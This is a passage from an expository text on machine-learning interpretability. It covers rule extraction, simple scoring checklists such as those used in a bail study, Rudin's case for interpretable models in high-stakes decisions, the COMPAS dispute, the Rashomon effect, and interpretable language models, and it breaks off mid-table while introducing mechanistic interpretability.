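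Each feature counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The total is the score from the first section's points system minus 2, so the lender approves when it is positive. The program searches for combinations of features that determine the sign of the total regardless of the other features. It finds two rules for approval, which are low debt with a high income and low debt with a stable job.

In a larger network, the program does this for the first layer of neurons and then combines the results layer by layer. In Lal and Mithal's example, a network classifies tomatoes as ripe or not from their color and size. Each of its two hidden neurons is positive only for red tomatoes that are medium or large, and the output is "ripe" only when at least one of these neurons is positive. The network's rule is therefore "ripe if red and not small".

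The extracted rules agree with the network on every possible input, but they show only which inputs lead to which output, not the steps in between. There can also be far too many rules to read. The program produced 12,802 rules for a network with just nine hidden neurons, trained on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Memorizing every distinct high earner in the training data would have taken only 1,793 rules.

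### Learning the rule directly from data

A developer can also skip the black box and fit a rule to the recorded outcomes. Fitting the rule to the black box's answers may work better, because the black box may have learned a smoother pattern than the raw records show. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) gives this as the usual reason for extracting a rule that will make the decisions itself. Lal and Mithal's results offer modest support. On four data sets, they trained one decision tree on the real outcomes and another on a neural network's answers to the same cases. The second tree was more accurate by 4.1 percentage points on one data set, 2.6 on another and 0.2 on a third, and the two tied on the fourth. Craven and Shavlik's advantage of almost 11 points on heart disease was unusually large by comparison.

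Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, learned rules from outcomes alone. They wanted checklists that a judge, doctor or manager could apply mentally, and their method, select, regress and round, has three steps:

1. Select a few features, at most k, by repeatedly adding the one that most improves the fit.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those features. This is a model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The version used here penalizes large weights, so some may shrink to zero.
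3. Rescale the weights so that the largest has size M, and round each one to the nearest whole number.

If βⱼ is the weight of feature j after the second step, its weight in the checklist is

wⱼ = round( M × βⱼ / max |βᵢ| )

Suppose a lender wants to score the risk of default with M = 3, and the regression gives weights of 1.8 for a previous default, −0.7 for a stable job and 0.4 for high debt. Multiplying each weight by 3/1.8 gives 3, −1.17 and 0.67, which round to 3, −1 and 1. An applicant with a previous default and a stable job scores 2. Rounding makes a stable job and high debt cancel exactly, although the regression gave the job more weight.

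Jung and colleagues tested the method on 21 public data sets, with tasks such as diagnosing heart disease, judging credit risks and telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. They measured performance by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Checklists with at most five features and weights from −3 to 3 had a mean AUC of 87%, about the same as logistic regressions that used all the features (20 on average). Random forests with all the features reached 92%. Rounding the weights lowered the AUC by less than one percentage point. A rival program that searches for the best whole-number weights, with up to six hours for each model, did no better. Each method's rules were right in 86% of cases on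 average.

To explain why so little is lost, Jung and colleagues treat simplification as random noise added to the scores of the full regression. Assume that the scores of positive and negative cases follow two bell curves of equal variance, and let γ be the variance of the noise divided by that variance. Then

AUC of the checklist = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full regression) / √(1 + γ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With γ = 0.5, an AUC of 90% falls only to 85%. The average γ on the 21 data sets was 0.22, which would reduce 90% to about 88%.

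This calculation doesn't cover the gap between regressions and random forests. A checklist that adds up points cannot represent a feature that helps some people and harms others. On one data set, about chess endgames, every model that only added up weighted features did badly. The researchers chose problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve with the given features, which excluded tasks such as recognizing images from pixels. Their results are strong evidence about tables of meaningful facts but provide none about photographs or free text.

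### The bail study

Jung and colleagues' most detailed test concerned defendants awaiting trial in a large American city. A judge either releases the defendant or sets bail, and many defendants who can't pay stay in jail. The only legally relevant risk in that jurisdiction was that the defendant would fail to appear in court. The data covered 165,000 cases of nonviolent offenses from 2010 to 2015. Judges had released 69% of the defendants without bail, and 15% of those released later missed a court date.

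The first five-feature checklist gave extra points for unstable housing and for certain types of defense attorney. Those facts did predict missed court dates, but a rule that used them could harm poorer defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only age and past failures to appear:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 18 to 20 | 3 |
| Age 21 to 30 | 2 |
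| Age 31 to 50 | 1 |
| Age 51 or over | 0 |
| No earlier failure to appear | 0 |
| One earlier failure | 2 |
| Two or more earlier failures | 3 |

The rule releases anyone with three points or fewer. A 40-year-old who has missed court once has three points and goes free, while a 25-year-old with the same record has four and must post bail.

The researchers estimated that this rule would release 79% of defendants instead of 69%, so a third fewer would need bail. The share who missed court would fall from 13.3% to 13.0%. The two-feature checklist performed almost as well as a random forest with all 64 features. For nearly every judge who had heard at least 1,000 of the cases, some cutoff on the checklist would have released more defendants and led to fewer missed court dates. This is partly because the checklist is consistent, while some judges released over 90% of defendants and others only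 half.

These figures are estimates because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. When the judge's decision matched the rule's, Jung and colleagues used the actual outcome. Otherwise, they used a second model's prediction. This requires an assumption called ignorability, which here means that among defendants with the same recorded facts, the ones judges released were as likely to appear in court as the ones they jailed would have been. The assumption would be false if judges noticed signs of unreliability in the courtroom that weren't in the records.

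The researchers therefore imagined a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could also double or halve the odds of missing court. The estimated rate of missed court dates typically varied by half a percentage point. When they tripled the odds instead, it varied by about one point. The study gives good reason to think that judges could release many more people with little or no increase in missed court dates. It does not establish that fewer defendants would miss court, because both shifts are larger than the estimated improvement of 0.3 points. Separate estimates from each judge's cases ranged from about 12% to 14%. That range includes the estimates for judges who already agreed with the rule nearly 80% of the time, so most of the outcomes in their cases were observed rather than estimated.

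The estimates also assume that judges would follow the rule. *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, by Katsikopoulos and Canellas, cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of a risk score that judges in Virginia used in sentencing. The score influenced sentences, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges seemed to use the score less over time.

### Why a simple rule might do better

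The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues have long defended rules of thumb that use few facts and combine them in simple ways. Katsikopoulos and Canellas draw on this work to argue that complicated algorithms' success at chess or Go is poor evidence of how well they will predict human behavior. The rules of a game stay fixed, but the circumstances of voters, borrowers and defendants are less stable. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit patterns in past cases that never recur, while a rule based on age and missed court dates relies on fewer such patterns. A rule of thumb also specifies which fact to consider first and when to stop, so a court can follow the reasoning and challenge it.

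Katsikopoulos and Canellas conclude from their review that complicated algorithms don't consistently predict behavior more accurately than simple rules, and have been less accurate at predicting elections, profiling criminals and granting bail. They don't dispute the success of complicated models with images or speech. Their criticism of a statistical forecast that gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election is weak, because an event with a 28.6% chance should happen more than a quarter of the time. Simple and complicated rules performed almost equally well on Jung and colleagues' bail data, and the random forest did better by five points on their 21 other data sets. This evidence supports Katsikopoulos and Canellas's practical proposal, that a complicated model should have to beat a simple rule before anyone adopts it, better than it supports a general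 claim that simple rules predict more accurately.

### How to validate a rule

A short rule can be clear, sensible and wrong. Before relying on one, its users can put it through the following procedure:

1. Fix the rule, its purpose and the highest acceptable failure rate before looking at any test cases.
2. If the rule is meant to describe a model, measure its fidelity on cases that played no part in finding it.
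3. If the rule is meant to make decisions, measure its accuracy against real outcomes in such cases.
4. Find out which kinds of case it gets wrong, and have someone who knows the field read it.
5. Test it again on the population in which people will use it.
6. Keep checking it in use, and stop using it when failures pass a limit set in advance.

**Fidelity on new cases.** Johansson and colleagues extracted decision trees from neural networks on 25 data sets. On new cases, the trees agreed with the networks 88% of the time on average. Estimates of this agreement based on the cases used to build the trees were six percentage points too high on average, and 19 points too high on the worst data set.

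**Accuracy on real outcomes.** For each rule, Ming and colleagues separately display errors in copying the model and the model's own errors about the world. Neither figure alone determines how often the rule is right. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, a model is right in 90% of cases, and a rule agrees with it in 90%. If the rule departs from the model only where the model is wrong, the rule is always right. If it departs only where the model is right, it adds errors in 10% of cases to the model's own 10%, so its accuracy is 80%. The rule's accuracy can be anywhere between 80% and 100%, and narrowing that range requires data on real outcomes.

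In Johansson and colleagues' averages, the networks were right in 80.6% of cases and the trees in 77.9%, and the two disagreed in 11.7%. The trees therefore replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 7% of cases, and a wrong answer with a right one in about 4.5%.

**Where the errors fall.** As the first section showed, "approve if debt is low" disagrees with the loan model only about applicants like the one the model refused. A test on 20 random applicants would include no such applicants about 7% of the time. The other half of the rule, "refuse if debt is high", always agrees with the model. A lender that used only that half and sent everyone else to a loan officer would have a rule with perfect precision and 50% coverage.

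Approving the applicant the model refused is a mistake if the rule is meant to describe the model, but not if the rule is meant to guide lending and the applicant would have repaid.

Fidelity can also be lowest where people most want an explanation. Lal and Mithal trained a tree on the answers of a network that judged whether cars were acceptable. The tree agreed with the network on 95.1% of the test cars, but on only 38.5% of those the network got wrong. The second figure is rough, because the percentages suggest there were only about 13 such cars. A developer who consulted the tree to find out why the network had made a mistake would usually find that the tree gave the other answer. Those disagreements would be improvements for someone who wanted to replace the network, because there were only two possible answers and the tree was right whenever it disagreed with a wrong one.

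One remedy is to report fidelity separately for each branch. Johansson and colleagues did so for a tree extracted from a network that predicted whether a molecule would block a certain human enzyme. They estimated a fidelity of at least 96% for one branch and between 45% and 66% for another, so users could rely on the first and ignore the second.

Bastani and colleagues showed the tree from their diabetes model to three physicians. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified some as low risk because they had an unrelated diagnosis, such as a fungal nail infection. The physicians suspected that patients with more diagnoses had seen a doctor more often and received advice that prevented diabetes. Records from 375 other healthcare providers fit this explanation: in the same age and cholesterol group, patients with no visits in the past year had a higher rate of diabetes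 than patients with one. If a clinic used the model to decide who needed preventive care, it might withdraw that care from people it had kept healthy. Measuring fidelity or accuracy on past records would not have revealed this problem, because the pattern in the records was real.

**A changed population.** Suppose a recession reduces both the share of applicants with a high income and the share with a stable job from 50% to 10%. The features remain unrelated, and half of the applicants still have low debt.

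| Applicants | Share before | Share after | Loan model | "Approve if debt is low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 50% | 50% | refuses | refuses |
| Low debt, with a high income or a stable job | 37.5% | 9.5% | approves | approves |
| Low debt, with neither | 12.5% | 40.5% | refuses | approves |

The rule's fidelity falls from 87.5% to 59.5%, although neither the rule nor the model has changed. Before the recession, the model would have approved three quarters of the people the rule approves; afterward it would approve fewer than one in five. A loan officer applying the rule would see no sign of the problem in daily work, because the officer looks only at debt, and the distribution of debt is the same as before.

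Real populations differ in similar ways. In Bastani and colleagues' data, 10% of patients at one healthcare provider had a recorded diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, an early sign of diabetes, compared with 1% at another. A rule based on that diagnosis would apply to ten times the share of patients at the first provider, perhaps only because that provider tested for the condition or recorded it more diligently.

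A rule of thumb that passes every test may still fail often if it was tested on only a few cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 95% confidence, 30 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 trials without a failure.

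The bound applies only if the test cases are a random sample from the population to which people will apply the rule. It also limits only the overall failure rate. If a rule always fails for one kind of applicant who makes up 1 in 1,000, a test of 300 random cases has a 74% chance of including none of them. To get the same assurance about a particular group, the lender needs n cases from that group.

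The calculation also assumes that the lender chose the rule before the test. If a developer tests 20 bad rules on separate samples, and each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Any rule that passes will look as well tested as a good one.

Suppose the lender still has its model and compares the rule with it on 100 new applicants each month. It should expect 12 or 13 disagreements before the recession and about 40 afterward. If it decides in advance to suspend the rule when disagreements reach 25 in a month, it will hardly ever suspend it by chance and will almost certainly notice the recession in the first month. Checking the rule against real outcomes takes longer, because loans take years to repay, and it leaves out refused applicants, who have no loan to repay. The lender could learn about them by approving a small random sample and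 accepting some losses. A cheaper precaution is to track the share of applicants with a high income and the share with a stable job, even though the rule uses neither.

### When the rules are too many to read

In *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023) object that a rule set that closely imitates a black box may contain hundreds of rules with complicated conditions, so that people can read each rule but can't grasp the whole set. They add that the imitation has its own logic, so it shows another way to reach similar answers rather than how the original model reached them.

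When Ming and colleagues trained their rule lists on more generated cases, the lists matched the original model's predictions more closely but grew much longer. They recommend adding cases only until the match is good enough or the list reaches an acceptable limit, such as 60 rules. Even a short list can confuse readers. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students a nine-line rule list for diabetes risk and asked a question that required them to see that only the first three lines mattered for certain patients. 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% for a similar question about a decision tree.

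A long list of rules may contain a useful shorter one. Lal and Mithal kept only the census rules that applied to at least one case in the training data. This reduced the list from 12,802 rules to 553, which still matched the network on 99.2% of test cases. But 553 rules are far more than anyone could apply unaided.

Adilova and colleagues suggest merging similar rules into broader ones and tolerating some exceptions. They measure a broader rule's quality by its coherence coefficient, the share of the original rules it covers that make the same prediction as it does. A broader rule that covers four original rules and contradicts one of them scores 0.75. Because the coefficient counts rules, not cases, a broader rule with that score could be wrong about most cases if the rule it contradicts applies to most of them. Users would still need to measure the broader rule's fidelity on actual cases.

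The objection is most serious when experts inspect a tree but the model still makes the decisions. If they shorten the tree until they can read it, they may remove the branches that show the model's worst behavior and then approve the model. A rule that replaces the model doesn't have to match it, so its users can shorten the rule as long as it remains accurate enough. They give up any extra accuracy the complicated model had. In Jung and colleagues' comparisons, that loss was five points of AUC on average across the public data sets and almost nothing in the bail cases, so a lender would have to measure it on its own loans.

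## Using a model simple enough to read

A developer may not need to build a black box if people can apply a short rule instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretable models should make the decisions that can seriously harm someone, as in bail, parole or medicine.

Rudin starts by pointing out that a readable copy that matched the black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong about some inputs.

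Rudin's next premise is that people can't tell which inputs the explanation gets wrong. If an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, a defendant who reads it doesn't know whether their own case is in the other 10%. Rudin concludes that the defendant can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the black box either. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself.

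The last premise is that an interpretable model usually predicts as well as a black box. Rudin has worked on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

The first premise holds for surrogates but not for counterfactuals. "A stable job would have been enough", for example, is exactly true of the loan model. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is instead that they don't help a decision maker who knows something that isn't in the database. A loan officer who has just seen the applicant's new job offer can't work out from "you needed $1,000 less debt" how much the offer should count. The 90% problem is also less serious if the developer measures fidelity separately for each branch of a surrogate, as Johansson and colleagues did. The premise about accuracy matters most, because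 a hospital would have good reason to turn down a readable model that missed more tumors.

### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin's main example of a mistaken explanation involves COMPAS, the secret score for the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores. Race affected the formula's result even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. According to Rudin, ProPublica mistook its own approximation for the model. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

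A small invented case shows how this can happen. A secret model flags every defendant with two or more earlier offenses and uses no other information. In the north of the city, half of the defendants have no earlier offenses and half have two. In the south, every defendant has exactly one. An outsider who sees only the results could fit this formula, where 1 means flagged:

flag = 0.5 × earlier offenses − 0.5 × lives in the south

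The formula is right about every defendant, but it makes the model seem to favor southerners when the model has no data on where anyone lives. The formula needs the neighborhood only because a straight line can't reproduce a sudden jump at two offenses. An outsider with access to the model could find the mistake by changing a defendant's address and running the model again, but nobody outside the company can do that with COMPAS.

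Rudin's criticism applies to the claim about what information COMPAS uses. Researchers can still measure whether its errors fall more heavily on Black defendants by comparing its scores with later arrests, without assuming anything about how the model works.

COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. Its secrecy causes other problems. The score ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Calculating the score also requires more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks got 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake, and a defendant who can't see the calculation would struggle to show that a mistake had affected the score.

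### Rule lists

Rudin sets COMPAS beside this list, which a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
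4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives on the Broward County data. The list also has faults that anyone can see. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record. It predicts no arrest for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offenses, but predicts one for a 22-year-old woman with the same record. A defense lawyer could raise any of these faults in court without technical help.

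CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the loss of accuracy that the developer would accept to make the list one rule shorter. Suppose a lender's records contain equal numbers of all eight kinds of applicant, and the right decision is always the one the loan model makes. Two rules are enough to get every case right: refuse if debt is high; otherwise refuse if income is low and the job is not stable; otherwise approve. One rule, "approve if debt is low", gets 1/8 of the cases wrong. With λ = 0.01, the two-rule list scores 0.02 and the one-rule list scores 0.135, so the program chooses two rules. With λ = 0.2, the scores are 0.4 and 0.325, and it chooses one.

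Trying every possible list of rules would take far too long even for a small data set. CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists without testing them, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Older programs such as CART, from 1984, build a tree one question at a time and never go back to change the early ones. Rudin says such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. When one of them does badly, the developer can't tell whether every small tree would do badly or the program missed a good one.

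### Scoring systems and additive models

A scoring system is a points checklist like the one in the bail study. Doctors have designed hundreds by hand. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months on a single medical score, adding and dropping variables and rounding the weights. A program called RiskSLIM does this as one optimization. It searches weights from −10 to 10 for the combination that minimizes

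average prediction loss + λ × number of features with a nonzero weight

where the loss is largest for confident mistakes. One result is a five-item score for the risk of arrest within three years of release. Rudin says that simply rounding the weights of a regression tends to produce inaccurate scores. Jung and colleagues' results don't support this, since rounding cost their checklists very little.

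Both kinds of model divide people into crude groups. An additive model can treat a quantity such as age more finely:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(debt) + …

Each f is a curve that the program learns from the data and that a person can look at. In a linear model, each extra year of age must change the score by the same amount. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, considers this wrong for every criminal justice or healthcare model she knows. For example, the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off, which a curve can show.

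*FlagGAM* (2026) describes the main ways to learn the curves. Explainable boosting machines, which Microsoft Research developed, build each curve from many small decision trees. Neural additive models use a separate small neural network for each feature. To explain one decision, the user reads the height of each curve at that person's values, and these heights add up exactly to the score. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the same curves explain both the whole model and each prediction.

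A plain additive model shares the checklist's main limitation, that the effect of one feature can't depend on the value of another. Developers can get around this by adding a term for a pair of features, such as age and income, which they can display as a colored grid. These extra terms improve accuracy but give people more to read.

### Why a simple and accurate model might exist

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complicated models. In the same paper he described the Rashomon effect, his name for the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. Rudin argues in the 2025 article that the Rashomon effect undermines Breiman's claim about accuracy, because if very many models are nearly as good as the best one, some of them are probably simple.

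The Rashomon set contains every model in a given class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error in that class. There are 256 possible models for the eight kinds of loan applicant, one for each way of dividing the kinds into approvals and refusals. Suppose the loan model's rule predicts perfectly who will repay, and the tolerance is five percentage points. Misjudging even one kind of applicant raises the error by 12.5 points, so the Rashomon set contains only that rule.

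Now suppose that luck reverses 30% of the outcomes. Some good applicants lose their jobs and default, and some bad ones inherit money and repay. The true rule is then right only 70% of the time. A model that misjudges one kind of applicant is right about that kind 30% of the time instead of 70%, so its overall accuracy is 65%, five points lower than the true rule's. The Rashomon set grows from one model to nine, and one of the nine is "approve if debt is low". A developer could easily miss the difference. If 12 of 100 test applicants are of the kind on which the two rules disagree, the simpler rule will do at least as well as the true one in about 12% of such tests.

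In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a longer series of steps that leads to the same result and includes the developer's own choices. Random outcomes make a model's measured error more variable, so complicated models fit accidents in the training set and do worse on new cases. Developers see this when they test on held-out data, and they switch to a simpler class of models. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. The researchers showed this last step on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also added errors to the outcomes in four real data sets, and the best depth for a decision tree fell as the errors increased.

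All of this depends on noise, meaning that people with identical recorded facts can have different outcomes. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy. The amount of noise also depends on what the lender records. Repayment may be close to random given three facts about an applicant and much less so given three hundred. All of this also assumes that simple models can closely approximate the complicated ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) treats a large Rashomon set as proof that a simpler accurate model exists, but only under assumptions of this kind. Neither condition is certain to hold for a particular problem, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) claims only that there is no trade-off "in many domains".

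### Comparisons on tables of data

Some of Rudin's evidence comes from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The algorithms the team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The power company's engineers could understand the simpler models, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, which led to significant improvements. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's group submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the interpretable models performed no worse than the black boxes.

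*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared a readable model, an explainable boosting machine, with several others. The researchers decided in advance that a difference in score of less than 0.005 would count as no meaningful loss. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, where 1 would be perfect. XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees, scored 0.8430 and 0.8439, and a neural network scored 0.8432. The best score, 0.8440, went to TabICL, a tabular foundation model, which has already learned from many other tables and can predict new cases from a table of examples without further training. TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, and the readable model took a tenth of a second.

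In other comparisons, readable models were sometimes less accurate. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), XGBoost beat plain additive models on 12 of 14 data sets where the task was to predict a number, and on 5 of 10 where it was to predict a category. The paper's method, CALM, lets a feature have different curves under different conditions. Where XGBoost was ahead, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap when predicting numbers and 31% when predicting categories. Allowing conditions to nest more deeply raised these figures to 49% and 41%, but made the model longer to read.

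The choice of readable model also affects how accurate the predictions are. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For predicting numbers, the best were explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. A study that compared a black box with one of the weaker methods would overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Methods that explicitly kept their models small took significantly longer to train.

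Tabular foundation models are the newest challenge to Rudin's position. In the 2025 article, Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". A few months later, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported that a foundation model ranked first on TabArena, a standard benchmark, well ahead of tuned tree-based models. *TabPFN-3* (2026) says that such models have become the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks.

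The advantage is less clear on medical data, where outcomes are often noisy. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores for TabPFN-3 and XGBoost on eight medical tables, and each did better on four. TabPFN-3's largest lead was 0.016, on heart disease, where scores varied by more than that between runs. Its largest deficit was 0.033, on intensive care records.

These results show that "can't" is too strong, but they support Rudin on the kind of problem that the noise argument is about. When the task is to predict what will happen to a person from a table of facts, a good additive model often loses little or no accuracy compared with a more complex model. On other tables it is often less accurate, and a developer has to compare the two models to know which kind of table they have.

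### Images

Image classification has little of the noise that produces a large Rashomon set, because an image either contains a chair or doesn't. A short list of rules about individual pixels would be useless anyway. Rudin's solution is to copy how experts explain a classification, by pointing to parts of the image.

Chen, Li and colleagues added a layer of prototypes to the end of an image network. During training, the network selects parts of training images typical of each class as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) likewise places such networks in the Rashomon set.

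The final sum decides the species, and people can read it. But an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities that go into it. A birdwatcher can learn that the network matched one bird's throat to another's, but not whether the match was based on color, texture or lighting.

### Language models built to be read

Language models predict text one piece at a time. Until recently, few people thought anyone could build an interpretable one that was competitive. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from January 2026, says that interpretable designs typically do worse than black boxes on large and complex tasks. It treats an interpretable alternative to the transformer, the standard type of network for language, as a future goal.

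One approach is to remove most of a model's connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers could then trace a complete calculation, such as how a model predicts whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers which type it is. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The mechanism has nine connections. Across 20 simple tasks, the mechanisms were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

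This is close to what Rudin means by interpretable, but sparser weights made the models worse at predicting code. Interpreting each mechanism also took a researcher about a day, even though Gao and colleagues had chosen tasks that looked simple. They say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run and are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

The opposite claim came from a company the following year. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the first "inherently interpretable" language model, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, described how it works. An ordinary language model converts the text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to calculate a score for every word it might produce. Steerling-8B first rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

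hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A concept can be a topic, such as Mediterranean cuisine, or a quality of the writing, such as sarcasm. Each concept has a list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how strongly the concept is present. The final step from hidden state to scores is linear, so each word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and from the remainder.

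Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, about 4% of them in the concept module, and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). To teach it the named concepts, the researchers had another program label more than a trillion tokens using over 33,000 concepts. The model also has three times as many unnamed concepts, which it learned by itself to cover what the named ones missed. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each word.

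To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models of two types, each with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the module caused a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computing power, rather than a penalty that grows. They then compared the full-size model with open models of similar size. The table gives average benchmark scores before and after training to follow instructions:

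| Model | Before (seven benchmarks) | After (six benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as competitive because its average score before instruction training is within roughly 10% of the average for the other models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, its average is about 26% below that of the five other models with scores. Neither figure shows how much interpretability alone lowers performance, because the models also differ in training data and computing power. The small models are a fairer comparison, but the concept library made up most of the parameters in the very smallest, which put them at a disadvantage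 and made later progress look faster.

Steerling-8B is also interpretable in a narrower sense than a rule list. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the entire model, and a transformer that nobody can read still determines which concepts are present. By the researchers' measure, the concepts, including the unnamed ones, account for 87.6% of the scores, and the remainder accounts for the rest. The researchers kept the remainder because removing it reduced the model's capability too much, which is direct evidence of a trade-off between interpretability and capability in their design.

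Steerling-8B therefore shows that developers can build some useful form of interpretability into a large language model. It does not show that anyone knows how to build a capable one whose whole procedure people can read. In their November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still write of neural networks in general that "we do not understand how they work".

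### A decisive comparison

The experiment still missing for language models would be expensive. A developer would train two models of Steerling-8B's size on the same data with the same computing power, one with the concept module and one without, then give both the same instruction training. A third version without the remainder would show how much performance is lost by sending everything through the concepts.

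For data in tables, a fair test would compare the best current black boxes, including foundation models, with the best current readable models. Rudin objects to comparing a 1984 tree program with a modern neural network. The researchers would fix in advance the largest loss of accuracy they would accept, as the cardiovascular study did, and test the models on new cases from where they will be used. They would also let each team revise its data after studying its model, because Rudin claims that readability helps most at this step, which is left out when finished models are compared on a fixed data set.

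Rudin has proposed a law that would produce much of this evidence. Any organization that introduced a black box for high-stakes decisions would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A stricter version would ban the black box wherever an interpretable model performed equally well.

### How large a readable model can be

Any such law would need a definition of "interpretable", and Rudin says no single definition can work for all purposes. For tables of data, Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. The 2025 article counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Many models presented as readable are larger than that. An additive model with 20 features has 20 curves, and including every pair of features adds 190 colored grids.

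A model's size matters less to someone who wants to understand a single decision than to someone who wants to understand the whole model. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions for each applicant can have 1,024 paths. A refused applicant can follow the ten answers that led to the refusal, but an auditor who wants to know whether the tree treats young applicants fairly may have to examine hundreds of paths.

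The label "interpretable" becomes doubtful when part of the model is an ordinary neural network. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) includes among its interpretable models one that adds a neural network covering all the features to a set of readable curves. The curves are a good guide to the model only if that network contributes little to the output. A developer can check by giving people the readable part alone and asking them to predict the model's output for new cases. Anyone who knows a person's age, sex and record can do this with the Broward County list, but not with the bird network, because the first step is calculating how similar two throats are, which only the network can do.

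## Recovering the computation inside the model

A developer who cannot replace a neural network with a readable model can still look inside it and try to work out how it reaches its answers. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Consider two programs that could make the loan model's decisions:

- Program A: debt is low AND (income is high OR the job is stable)
- Program B: (debt is low AND income is high) OR (debt is low AND the job is stable)

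Like the first section's three programs, these two make the same eight decisions, so LIME and SHAP can't distinguish them. But program A has a step that checks whether the applicant has a high income or a stable job, regardless of debt. Program B has no such step and instead checks debt twice, once together with income and once with the job.

An engineer can tell the programs apart by overwriting the result of one internal step while leaving the inputs alone, which is called an intervention. The table shows what happens to two applicants:

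| Intervention | Low debt, high income, stable job | High debt, low income, no stable job |
|---|---|---|
| None, in either program | approves | refuses |
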